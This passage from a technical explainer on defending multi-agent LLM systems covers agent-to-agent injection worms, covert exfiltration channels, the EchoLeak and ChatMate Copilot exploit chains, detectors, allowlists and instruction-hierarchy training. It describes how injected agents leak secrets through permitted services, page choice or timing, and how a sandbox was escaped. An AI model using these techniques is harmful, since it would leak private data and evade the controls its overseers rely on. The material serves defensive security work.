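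In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved the test to unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a widely used framework, on an isolated network. The unauthorised Cline release had installed OpenClaw. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63 percent of attacks succeeded, and the instruction spread through as many as five agents in a row. It spread less well when models had to retell it, because they gradually changed its wording. Similar attacks worked about as often on Hermes Agent, a framework with separate code.

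OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely. But none of the public OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had turned on the controls needed to break the cycle. The attack also depended on agents changing the instructions they load at startup, so making those files read-only for the agent is a sensible precaution. Defenders can also look for the same unusual passage in messages from several agents. Triedman and colleagues report that the Morris II researchers built a filter on a similar principle, which compares each new email with the earlier ones in its chain.

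A simple calculation shows why the number of contacts matters. Let c be the number of other agents that each infected agent contacts, and p the chance that it passes the instruction to any one of them. The average number of new cases per case is

R = c × p

With six contacts and a 0.3 chance of infecting each, R is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. One infected agent infects 1.8 others on average, those infect 3.24 more, and the fifth round adds about 19. If the company cuts the contacts to three, R falls to 0.9 and each round is, on average, smaller than the last. The outbreak then dies out after an average of 10 cases, counting the original.

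These numbers are only illustrative, and they rest on several assumptions:

- Every contact is an agent that has not yet caught the instruction.
- All agents have the same number of contacts and the same chance of passing the instruction on.
- An infected agent gets one chance with each contact, and the outcomes are independent.
- Nobody detects the outbreak or cleans up an infected agent.

In real systems, agents' contacts overlap, which slows the spread, but repeated messages speed it up. If each infected agent gets two chances to infect each contact, p rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and even three contacts give an R of 1.53. Cutting contacts therefore works best along with a limit on how often agents message each other. A low R also doesn't protect the first agent infected, which might be the one that makes payments.

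*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured the same quantity for false claims. R was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring, but 1.21 in a network where a few agents had most of the connections. False claims may spread differently from instructions, but the result supports the point that the same agents can have an R above or below 1 depending on how they are connected.

### What an authenticated message proves

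Agents can sign their messages so that recipients know who sent them. The sender's software computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the recipient's software checks it. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed this exact text. If the message also includes its recipient, an expiry time and a number that works only once, an attacker can't redirect it or resend it later.

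A signature stops an impostor from posing as the main agent, but it doesn't show that the content is safe or that the sender wrote it for a good reason. In the planted email attack, the main agent really does send the payment task, so its signature is valid even though a stranger influenced the agent.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested signed messages in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Each message also carried a provenance record listing the original agent, the task and every contributor. The study tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate for each kind. Signing and provenance records together reduced the success rate of injections through messages between agents from 31 to 2.8 percent. The rate for injections through tool results stayed at 43 percent,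 because a poisoned document reaches the agent through a tool, not through another agent.

The fall to 2.8 percent is surprisingly large. Paul and Nandy explain that injected text can't forge a signature, but in one of the attacks in this group, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, which it could presumably sign like any other message. The provenance record may have stopped some of the attacks, or the test may have delivered them in unsigned messages. The study doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, so a team that adds only signatures can't assume it will get the same improvement.

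Paul and Nandy added three more defences, including restrictions on each agent's tools, and report that 4.2 percent of attacks succeeded overall, although the rates in their table average about 3.2 percent. They used a fixed set of attacks and acknowledge that attackers who adapt could do better.

For the expenses assistant, the employee's signature is the most valuable one. The payment form can sign the payee and amount that the employee entered, and the main agent can then pass on the signed form but cannot change it. The payment system checks that an employee approved these exact details, whichever agents handled the form. Signatures between the agents are still useful for tracing an attack afterwards.

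### How the layout of a network changes the risk

In a chain, each agent passes work to the next. In a star, a central agent communicates with all the others, as the main agent does in the expenses assistant. In a mesh, agents can contact each other directly. Several 2026 studies compare these layouts, and their rankings differ.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 designs on browser, coding and desktop tasks. The attacker was a malicious user making harmful requests, so the results show how design affects refusals and give only indirect evidence about injections from outside. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents completed. Each of the three networks used four specialised agents.

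| Layout | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous network for browser tasks and the least dangerous for the other two kinds of task. Hagag and colleagues think the difference depends on how much of the task each agent sees. In the browser star, the central agent broke a harmful request into harmless-looking steps, such as clicking a button, and no specialist saw the whole request. In the mesh, every agent could see the goal and refuse. The coding chain ran from design to testing, so a harmful request probably looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

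Results also depended on the model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks in any design and none of the coding tasks. Sharing all memory between agents, which could let them see the whole task, helped consistently in only one of six comparisons.

Other studies examine networks in which an attacker already controls an agent. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found that a single such agent could talk the whole network into a wrong answer if it was stubborn and persuasive enough. Its influence depended largely on how the agents were connected. The researchers explain this with a model from sociology, in which each agent's next opinion is a weighted mix of its starting opinion, its current one and those of its neighbours. In a star-shaped network, the central agent is a neighbour of every other agent, so its opinion is part of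 every mix.

Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, replaced some agents' answers with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed. Decisions changed most in chains and rings and least in meshes and fully connected networks, probably because agents in the latter two also heard from neighbours with unaltered answers. In a star, replacing the central agent's answers changed more decisions than replacing an outer agent's. In very small teams, however, the layout may hardly matter. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in teams of three or four agents, and the error reached the final result in 89 to 100 percent of runs, whether the team was a chain, a star or a mesh.

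These last three studies tested persuasion, bias and errors, so their percentages don't apply directly to prompt injection. An injection can also succeed through a single agent with the right tool, without the majority that an opinion needs in many of these networks. The advantage of the central position is easy to explain, though, and probably carries over. In the expenses assistant, the main agent is at the centre and also reads strangers' mail, so outside text enters at about the worst place.

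### When a separate agent is worth adding

The main argument for separate agents is isolation, since a company can keep dangerous tools away from any agent that reads risky content from outside. Hagag and colleagues found some support for simple separation in browser tasks. When one agent planned and a single other agent carried out the plan, the share of harmful tasks completed fell from 10 to 5 percent. They suggest the planner was in a better position to refuse.

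The same study also has the best evidence against it. Splitting the work between two specialists raised the share to 38 percent, and most of the multi-agent designs did worse than a single agent. These agents did slightly better at ordinary browser tasks, so a company that tested only performance would have preferred the more dangerous design. More agents also mean more boundaries to secure. If every agent can message every other agent, a network of n agents has n(n − 1) one-way links, or 6 for three agents and 30 for six.

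Both arguments are right, but for different designs. Isolation depends on what can pass between the agents, and a link that carries free text can carry an injection in one direction and private data in the other. If a research subagent returns a paragraph, a web page's author can still use it to send instructions to the main agent. If the subagent can return only a price between 50 and 1,000 dollars and a currency from a fixed list, the author can still falsify the price but can't send instructions.

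A new agent is therefore worth adding if it lets the company take authority away from an existing one and the link between them can be this narrow. A subagent that reads outside mail and returns only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount would meet both conditions, as long as the main agent loses its own access to the mailbox. The payments subagent is hard to justify. Once it receives only a signed form with a payee and an amount, it has nothing to interpret, and an ordinary program could make the payment without processing text that might contain injected instructions.

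## Finding and closing outbound and covert channels

Narrow links between agents don't stop information from leaving the company. The expenses assistant's main agent still reads private mail and can send messages and fetch web pages. An attacker who steers the agent may only need it to send a message or fetch a page to get information out. If the company restricts these tools, the attacker can try a less obvious method, such as encoding information in the order in which the agent opens permitted pages.

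### Ordinary channels and covert ones

An agent abuses an ordinary channel when it leaks data through a tool for sending data, for example by emailing bank details to a stranger. Software can check the recipient and content of such a message. A covert channel carries information through something that wasn't meant for communication, or in a way that the company's policy forbids. Suppose an agent may open any of 16 pages on a hotel's website. Each request looks normal, but if an attacker has given each page a meaning and can read the website's logs, the agent's choice of page passes information to the attacker.

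In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on confidential data without letting it pass that data to anyone else. Blocking the obvious routes is not enough, because a program can also signal through what Lampson called channels "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, it can make a computer alternately busy and idle, and another program on the same computer can measure the difference. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies this idea to agents. A program that leaks data this way has to be hostile from the start, but an honest developer's agent can become hostile when it reads an injection.

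Security engineers usually divide covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver can read, such as which page it requests or how many spaces it puts in a message. In a timing channel, the sender varies when something happens, such as how long it waits between two requests. Defenders need to know which they are dealing with because the remedies differ. Putting every message into a standard form can limit a storage channel, but a timing channel needs a different remedy, such as sending messages on a fixed schedule.

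### Measuring a channel in bits

Some covert channels are too slow to be worth an attacker's time, so defenders measure the risk by capacity, the amount of information a channel can carry. If an agent can freely choose one of N options, and an outsider can tell which one it chose, each choice carries at most

log₂ N bits

A free choice among 16 addresses that the company has approved carries 4 bits. Sending a 128-bit encryption key therefore takes 128 / 4 = 32 requests, or 3.2 minutes at ten requests a minute.

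This calculation assumes that the agent has the key in its context and makes no mistakes, and that the outsider sees every choice in the right order. Mistakes would slow the leak down. But the agent may be able to vary its timing as well as its choice of page, which would speed the leak up.

The table shows how capacity depends on what the company permits. The first row assumes 64 possible characters per position, or 6 bits per character.

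| What the agent may request | Bits per request | Requests needed for a 128-bit key | Time at ten a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any address on one website, with 100 characters of its own choosing | 600 | 1 | 6 seconds |
| Any of 16 fixed addresses | 4 | 32 | 3.2 minutes |
| Any of 4 fixed addresses | 2 | 64 | 6.4 minutes |
| One fixed address, which it can request or leave alone | 1 per opportunity | 128 opportunities | 12.8 minutes |

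An allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, can't stop all leakage on its own. If it lists only websites, the agent can write data into the rest of the address. If it lists exact addresses, the agent can still signal by which one it requests, and even with a single address it can leak one bit by choosing whether to send the request. Metere accepts that a defender can never rule out that last bit, and aims instead to keep the channel's capacity too low to be useful.

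How low that is depends on the secret. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so four requests, each to one of the 16 addresses, would reveal it. Whether the company plans to close an office is a single bit. Slowing the channel can protect a long key, but the only reliable way to protect such a short secret is to keep it out of the agent's context.

### Listing what an outsider could observe

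To find the channels, a team should list everything an outsider could see of the agent's work. This covers more than the places where the company stores private data. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the private items a system uses in a task from those an attacker can recover from its visible behaviour. In the paper's tests, attackers recovered nearly everything agents retrieved from memory. Systems that looked up documents leaked often but usually incompletely, and leaks through tools depended heavily on what the tools exposed.

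For the expenses assistant, the list might look like this:

| Channel | What it can reveal | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | The address, including any data written into it | The website's owner and any service that relays the request |
| Automatic link previews | An address in a message or answer, even if nobody clicks it | The owner of the linked website |
| Name lookups | The name of the site the agent wants to reach | Whoever runs the name server for that site |
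| Tool arguments | Any text the agent puts in a call | Whoever runs the tool's server |
| Shared memory | Notes from other employees' tasks | Everyone whose agent reads that memory |
| Logs | Prompts, tool results and error messages | Administrators, and any supplier that stores the logs |
| Files | Text, file names and hidden properties | Anyone who receives a copy |

Name lookups are an easily overlooked way to leak data. Before a program can contact a website, it asks a name server for the site's numeric address, and that request may reach a server that the site's owner controls. If the harness looks up the name before checking the allowlist, data placed in the name can leak even if the harness then blocks the connection.

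Two related studies divide an agent system into seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs and files. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. Each task came with private details, some of which it didn't require, and the researchers counted a leak whenever an unneeded detail appeared. They recorded all seven channels but measured only three at scale, in 4,979 runs with five models from 2024. Private details leaked into final answers in 27.2 percent of runs, into shared memory in 46.7 percent and into messages between agents in 68.8 percent.

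At least one of those three channels leaked in 68.9 percent of runs. Checking only final answers would have missed the leak in 41.7 percent of all runs, or about three-fifths of the runs that had one. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7 percent as the share of violations missed, which understates the result. Single agents leaked in their final answers more often than multi-agent systems did, at 43.2 percent, so a check on answers alone would make switching to several agents look like a clear improvement.

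Only some of these leaks are exfiltration. An unnecessary detail in a message between two of the company's own agents harms nobody until someone without permission can read it, which might happen if an outside supplier stores the logs.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) compares eight agent frameworks on the same 485 tasks, with the same model in each. Tool arguments and results had the highest leak rates, followed by files, messages between agents and shared memory. Final answers leaked much less. The high rates for tools may partly reflect the test's design, because a fixed program supplied the tools' inputs and results. Another part of the study counted only what agents had written themselves. There, tool arguments and shared memory disclosed an average of 0.09 private values per run, compared with 0.32 for answers, messages, logs and files. Both results support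 checking more than the final answer, but they don't establish which channel a team should check first.

Overall leak rates varied widely by framework, from 43.4 percent with AutoGen to 0.3 percent with Google's Agent Development Kit. Low rates can be misleading, though, because agents in some frameworks often got the private values wrong.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter, RECONS, that checks whether a recipient may have a private value before disguising or removing it. It reduced unauthorised disclosures from 96.7 to 29.3 percent and preserved 94.1 percent of authorised ones. Removing every private value that the software detected reduced leaks about as much, to 28.3 percent, but preserved only 20.5 percent of authorised disclosures. In 95.5 percent of the leaks that RECONS missed, the software hadn't recognised the private value. Filters of this kind are best at finding data with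 a fixed format, such as account numbers. In one set of runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, agents passed on such identifiers in at most 3.7 percent of cases and criminal histories in 63.6 percent.

### Restricting destinations

A destination control depends less on recognising private data, because it decides where a request may go. It should refuse any address that isn't on its list, and do so before looking up the name. It must also recheck the address whenever a website redirects the request, and the agent must not be able to edit the list.

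Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, compared this kind of control with several others. They built an agent from a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and put a secret in its context. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The agent's software automatically fetched a preview of the page, which contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. They tried four places for the instruction, direct and redirected links, and sending the secret whole or in four parts, and ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

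The agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1 percent. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the answer the user received showed no sign of the leak.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. About 77 percent of runs that split the secret reached the server, compared with 99 percent when the agent sent it whole. Splitting can defeat a filter that looks for a complete secret in one request, but the study's figures on this are unreliable. They show a lower chance of finding sensitive data in the first three requests than in the first request alone, which is impossible under the study's definition.

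The researchers then tested defences on one of the 16 combinations, with 30 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the server | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and markers together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of websites | 100% | 0% |
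| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" in the address | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking data in the address | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the most convincing, because the agent tried to leak the secret in every run and the software blocked every attempt. The filters are harder to judge. With the last one, the agent never tried to send anything, so the filter was never tested. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking data while the filter was on, but they don't explain how the model could have detected the filter.

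The conditions favoured the attacker because the secret was in plain view and the agent had only minimal instructions. A stronger model might resist more of these attacks. But the test was also easy for the allowlist, because the researchers chose a server that was obviously not on it. They warn that real attackers could go through a legitimate website that has been compromised or that redirects visitors elsewhere.

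EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) depended on such a permitted destination. Aim Labs found several ways to exploit this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported them to Microsoft (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Copilot had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and data could leave through its answers.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces a leak of private data from Microsoft's Copilot through four failed controls. Microsoft's injection filter didn't recognise the attacker's email. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The program that displayed the answer loaded images automatically, so private data in an image address could be sent out without a click. The company's rules limited where images could come from, but a permitted Microsoft Teams service would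 fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker's server.

Microsoft fully fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes the kinds of links and images involved from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some tasks. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real victim. Willison noted that similar leaks through links had already appeared in a dozen products.

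The Teams service failure is the most useful one for other developers to study. Allowing a service that will fetch any address it receives amounts to allowing the whole internet. Developers should therefore test every entry on their allowlist for forwarding and redirection. They should also turn off automatic images and previews in the agent's answers, or load them only from addresses that the harness itself has written.

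### Reducing the agent's choices and capping the rate

Once the destinations are fixed, the company can reduce what the agent chooses. When an employee asks about a hotel, ordinary software can look up the hotel's page in a table and fetch it, so the agent never writes an address. Software can also put the fields of a message in a fixed order and use standard wording for routine replies.

Even a strict form leaves the agent some capacity to send hidden information. Suppose the agent can ask a hotel for a price by entering any arrival date in the next 365 days and a stay of one to fourteen nights. That makes 365 × 14 = 5,110 combinations, or about 12.3 bits per enquiry. If the harness instead copies the dates from the employee's request, the agent can't use them to signal.

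Limiting the number of requests reduces the remaining capacity. If the assistant may make only two requests per task to the 16 addresses, it can leak 2 × 4 = 8 bits in a task that uses both. Counting tasks with one request or none raises the number of possible signals from 256 to 273, or about 8.1 bits. A single task would reveal about a sixteenth of a 128-bit key, and an attacker would have no realistic chance of guessing the rest.

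But an attacker who can influence 16 tasks could collect the whole key. A busy assistant might complete that many in a morning, so the company also needs a limit that applies across tasks. If the limit is ten requests a day, the agent could leak at most 40 bits a day through its choice of address, and leaking the whole key would take a little over three days. If the company also replaces the key every day, the attacker never gets more than a third of any one key.

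Metere applies the same idea to whole messages with an outbound monitor that tracks the capacity for each destination as a bucket of tokens. Each token is worth one bit, and the bucket refills at a fixed rate. A scanner estimates how many bits of hidden data a message could contain. For example, a block of encoded text can carry up to 6 bits per character. Once monitoring is in full force, the message uses up one token for each estimated bit, and when the bucket is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

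If the bucket holds B bits and refills at r bits an hour, the most that can leave in t hours is

B + r × t

A 40-bit bucket that refills at 10 bits an hour lets up to 280 bits out in a day, enough for two 128-bit keys. Refilling at 3 bits an hour reduces the daily total to 112, but the slower refill could disrupt genuine messages. If the scanner mistakes a six-character booking reference for encoded data, it will deduct 36 bits and nearly empty the bucket.

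The ledger gives each destination its own budget, so an attacker who can observe five permitted destinations gets five times as much. It also depends on the scanner's estimate, which would probably be zero for a choice between 16 ordinary pages because none of them looks like encoded data. A separate limit on the total number of requests would help with both problems.

The rest of the monitor tries to destroy hidden data. It removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, standardises spacing and can have another model reword the message. To measure the result, Metere had a test program hide random bits in messages and a matching decoder try to recover them. If X is the hidden bit and Y the recovered one, the surviving capacity is their mutual information:

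I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum covers every combination of hidden and recovered bit. If the two always match and both values are equally common, the result is 1 bit. If the recovered bit is independent of the hidden one, the result is 0. Partly damaging the channel slows a leak but doesn't stop it. A decoder that is right 75 percent of the time still gets about 0.19 bits from each hidden bit, so leaking a 128-bit key would take at least about 680 hidden bits.

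In its default mode, the monitor closed all five channels that relied on invisible characters, look-alike letters or the order of fields. It left the four that used spacing, punctuation, choice of synonyms or encoded blocks fully open, although it raised an alert every time. When every stage enforced its decisions, the monitor closed all nine. The default mode doesn't enforce every stage because the stricter ones can damage legitimate messages, such as a carefully spaced table.

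Rounding the sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at a constant rate closed it. Image channels can be even harder to close, because the monitor can't remove all differences in brightness between images without ruining them. It reduces brightness to eight levels instead, which leaves a channel of up to 3 bits per image.

A result of zero here means only that the decoders in the test recovered nothing. A cleverer attacker could use an encoding that Metere didn't try. Each text result also rests on only 20 trials, and Metere designed both the monitor and the attacks against it. If the model that rewords messages is unavailable, the monitor skips that step and lets the message continue, so an attacker might benefit from an outage.

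### Measuring at the network

A team can check all these controls by planting a fake secret, running the agent on test pages that try to steal it, and recording the traffic that leaves. The agent's answers are poor evidence, because 95 percent of the leaks in Lan and colleagues' experiment did not show in them. The team should also run harmless pages for comparison, and search the traffic for pieces of the secret as well as the whole.

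A covert leak may contain no recognisable piece of the secret. To look for such a leak, a team can run the same task with two different secrets and compare the traffic. If the destinations, message sizes or waiting times consistently differ, the secret may be influencing them.

Ogundoyin and Ikram tried a similar comparison on 244 pairs of runs in which no private value appeared openly. A simple classifier using features such as the number of tool calls could tell the two runs apart 56.6 percent of the time after five turns, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By turn 20, it was no better than guessing. One run in each pair had always gone first, so the order could have caused the early difference. A team that uses this method should randomise the order and repeat each run several times. The agents in this study weren't trying to hide anything, so the result is weak evidence of what an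 injected agent could do.

The recording point has to be outside the machine that runs the agent's code, as the ChatMate attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows. Copilot runs code in a sandbox with no internet access, for jobs such as analysing a spreadsheet. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Rubrik Zero Labs, 2026) reports that hidden instructions in a document could get Copilot to run hostile code there, despite a check on what the code did. The sandbox's network block held, but the server hosting the sandbox was connected to the internet. Ori Lahav, who found the flaws, broke out of the sandbox and took control of that server.

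Lahav could then use the host's connection in both directions, so an attacker could send Copilot new prompts and read its answers, with the victim's access to mail and files. The victim would see only a harmless reply about the document. Microsoft fixed the flaws before Lahav recorded the public demonstration, so the recording simulates the connection to the attacker. The attack did not break the separation between customers' systems.

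Rubrik Zero Labs lists five faults. Two were in the sandbox service and let a program inside the sandbox gain administrator rights and reach the host's network. The other three were in a service on the host, which accepted requests without authentication and let them specify files outside the intended folder and add lines to a configuration file. Lahav got stuck and put the work aside for about a month before finding a way out of the sandbox. *Phantom Keystrokes*, Rubrik's summary for business readers, describes the attack as "relatively easy to do" (Fiehler, 2026), which may be true of repeating the finished attack but not of developing it.

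Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the administrator-rights flaw on 19 March and the escape to the host in mid-April. On 9 June, it published *Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-32193, which rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists no known attacks. Copilot customers don't need to do anything, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*, a Japanese report on Lahav's November briefing. But the faulty host service also runs on Azure Kubernetes Service, which companies use to run their own software, and Microsoft tells those customers in the advisory to update.

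At the briefing, Lahav said the escape was possible because the sandbox exposed more to attack than it needed to. A company that runs its own sandbox can reduce this exposure by removing every host service the sandbox doesn't need and requiring authentication for the rest. The host needs some internet access, for example to download software, but a firewall outside the host can limit it to the destinations it needs. Agents' messages to each other can also carry hidden content that people and monitoring software miss, so companies have to enforce isolation below the model, in the operating system and the network. To test that isolation, they should try to reach a forbidden address from both the host and the sandbox, then check the firewall's own log for what got through.

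## Checking what the agent reads and what it produces

A firewall can stop an agent from contacting a forbidden address, but it doesn't examine the text the agent reads or the calls it makes through permitted tools. Developers can add checks on both. Input checks are designed to keep an injection from influencing the model, and output checks to keep the model's text from doing damage in whatever program receives it. Output checks are generally more dependable because ordinary software can enforce many of them with fixed rules.

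### Marking and removing outside text

The easiest input check is to mark outside text. The harness puts special markers around the text or alters it throughout in a recognisable way, and the developer instructs the model to treat any marked text as data. Microsoft's Spotlighting works like this. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model is less likely to lose track of it.

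David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking outside content makes injection harder, and says that even putting the content inside XML tags can help. But a marker, like a role label, is only more input to the model's prediction, and an attacker doesn't have to contradict it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the outside content. Their injected text presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the task doesn't help much against such text, because the agent takes the malicious action in order to do the task.

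The harness can also remove suspect passages before the model reads them. A program can do some of this without judgement by stripping out invisible characters, comments in a page's code and text that a browser wouldn't display, which is where Khodayari and colleagues found most injections on public websites.

Visible text is harder to filter, because something has to decide which sentences are suspect. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. A second model can look for suspicious passages, but it has to read the injection. If it also rewrites the email, the attacker may influence the new version. It would be safer if the model returned only the positions of the passages and ordinary software deleted them. An injection could then cause legitimate text to be deleted or prevent malicious text from being deleted, but it couldn't add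 text.

Deletion also loses information. A hotel's email may ask guests to quote a booking number when they pay, and the employee needs that instruction even though it comes from an outsider. Bhattarai and Vu point out that a filter that examines only text will miss words in a picture, which matters here because the expenses assistant probably gets half its receipts as photographs.

### Detectors and false alarms

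A detector is usually a small classifier trained on harmless text and known injections. It scores each item, and the harness blocks anything above a threshold. Companies like detectors because they can add one without changing the main model. However, a detector can miss unfamiliar attacks. It can also flag harmless text, which can make the detector unusable.

Suppose one item in 100,000 is malicious. A detector catches 99 percent of malicious items and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. A million items then include 10 malicious ones, and the detector raises

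10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. A person who spends a minute on each will need 167 hours to find ten attacks, and will probably stop paying attention long before then.

In general, if b is the share of items that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless items it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

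(b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Raising the detection rate d from 99 to 100 percent would add one real alarm per 10 million items. Reducing the false alarm rate f would do far more to raise the share of alarms that are real, but for that share to reach half, f would have to fall to about 0.001 percent, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless items.

The base rate of one in 100,000 is invented, but it is close to the one web page in 124,000 on which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed an injection. At a company under active attack, the base rate would be higher and a larger share of alarms would be real. The 99 percent detection rate is less reliable than it looks, because it was measured on the attacks in the test collection, and an attacker can keep rewording an email until the detector misses it.

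The harm from a false alarm depends on what the harness does next. If it discards the flagged item, the agent loses the data along with any injection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which PromptGuard, a widely used detector, blocked most attacks, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19 percent of users' tasks.

The harness could instead keep the email and withdraw some of the agent's authority for that task, so that an employee has to confirm any payment or outgoing mail. A false alarm then leads to an extra confirmation rather than a lost receipt. David C recommends a stricter version, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista and needs no detector. Whenever a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant that had just read a stranger's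 email could do only what the company would let the stranger do.

### Parsing tool results into typed fields

Strict parsing limits what outside text can contain, so nobody has to judge whether it is malicious. The harness runs a tool's result through ordinary code that extracts the expected fields, checks each one against a type, and discards everything else. For a hotel bill, the fields might be an eight-digit invoice number, an amount between 0.01 and 5,000, a date, and a currency from a fixed list. Like the narrow links between agents, these fields are too restricted to carry instructions.

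This works well when the source is structured, such as an electronic invoice or a reply from a booking system. Most hotel bills are ordinary emails or scans, so another model has to find the values. That model reads the whole bill and may follow an injection in it. If it has no tools, and the harness checks its answer against the same types, the worst it can do is return a wrong value.

Typed fields don't prevent wrong values, which can still cause serious harm. But the parser reliably records which field each value came from. This prevents the confusion about senders and authors that agent data injection depends on, as long as later software uses the parser's record instead of asking the model.

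The most common way to undo this protection is to add a free-text field. For example, if a developer adds a "notes" field of up to 2,000 characters to hold a hotel's cancellation policy, the email can again carry instructions to the agent. If employees need such notes, the harness can show them directly to the employee and leave them out of the agent's context.

### Training a model to rank instructions

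Developers can also train a model to treat instructions differently depending on their source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents this as a remedy for several problems, including forbidden content, leaks of private information and prompt injection. OpenAI first proposed such a hierarchy in 2024. Under that proposal, the model was to consider whether a lower-priority instruction fits the goals of the higher-priority ones. Willison noted in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that the proposal did not tell models to refuse every instruction in untrusted text, because some are harmless.

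Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the current rule exactly. The order of priority is system, developer, user, tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role. Starting from the top, the model should narrow the set at each step:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response remains

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

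Suppose the developer of the expenses assistant forbids payments to new accounts, an employee asks for a summary of a hotel's email, and the email asks for payment to a new account. No response can satisfy both the developer and the email, so the model should ignore the email's request. But if the email asks the assistant to send the hotel a copy of the summary, no higher-priority instruction rules that out, so the formula, read literally, allows it. The model has a reason to refuse only if the developer has forbidden such messages or the model infers that the employee wouldn't want one sent.

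To train the behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks, each with a high-priority rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program to check whether a response obeyed it. A second model then wrote a conflicting low-priority message, tried it on the model in training, and revised it several times based on the results. The model in training earned a reward when it obeyed the rule. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as failure, because otherwise the model could have learned to refuse whenever a password came up.

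The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent, so it still failed nearly one time in eight. After the training, judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model slightly less often, 66 percent of the time instead of 71 percent.

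Academic researchers have tried similar training on open models. StruQ reserves special separators for the instruction and the data, removes any copies of them from the data, and trains the model to follow only the instruction part. SecAlign shows the model pairs of responses to the same injected input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and trains it to prefer the first. Meta SecAlign applies the method to larger models and to agents, and reports that only 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo.

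### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the twelve protect against prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model.

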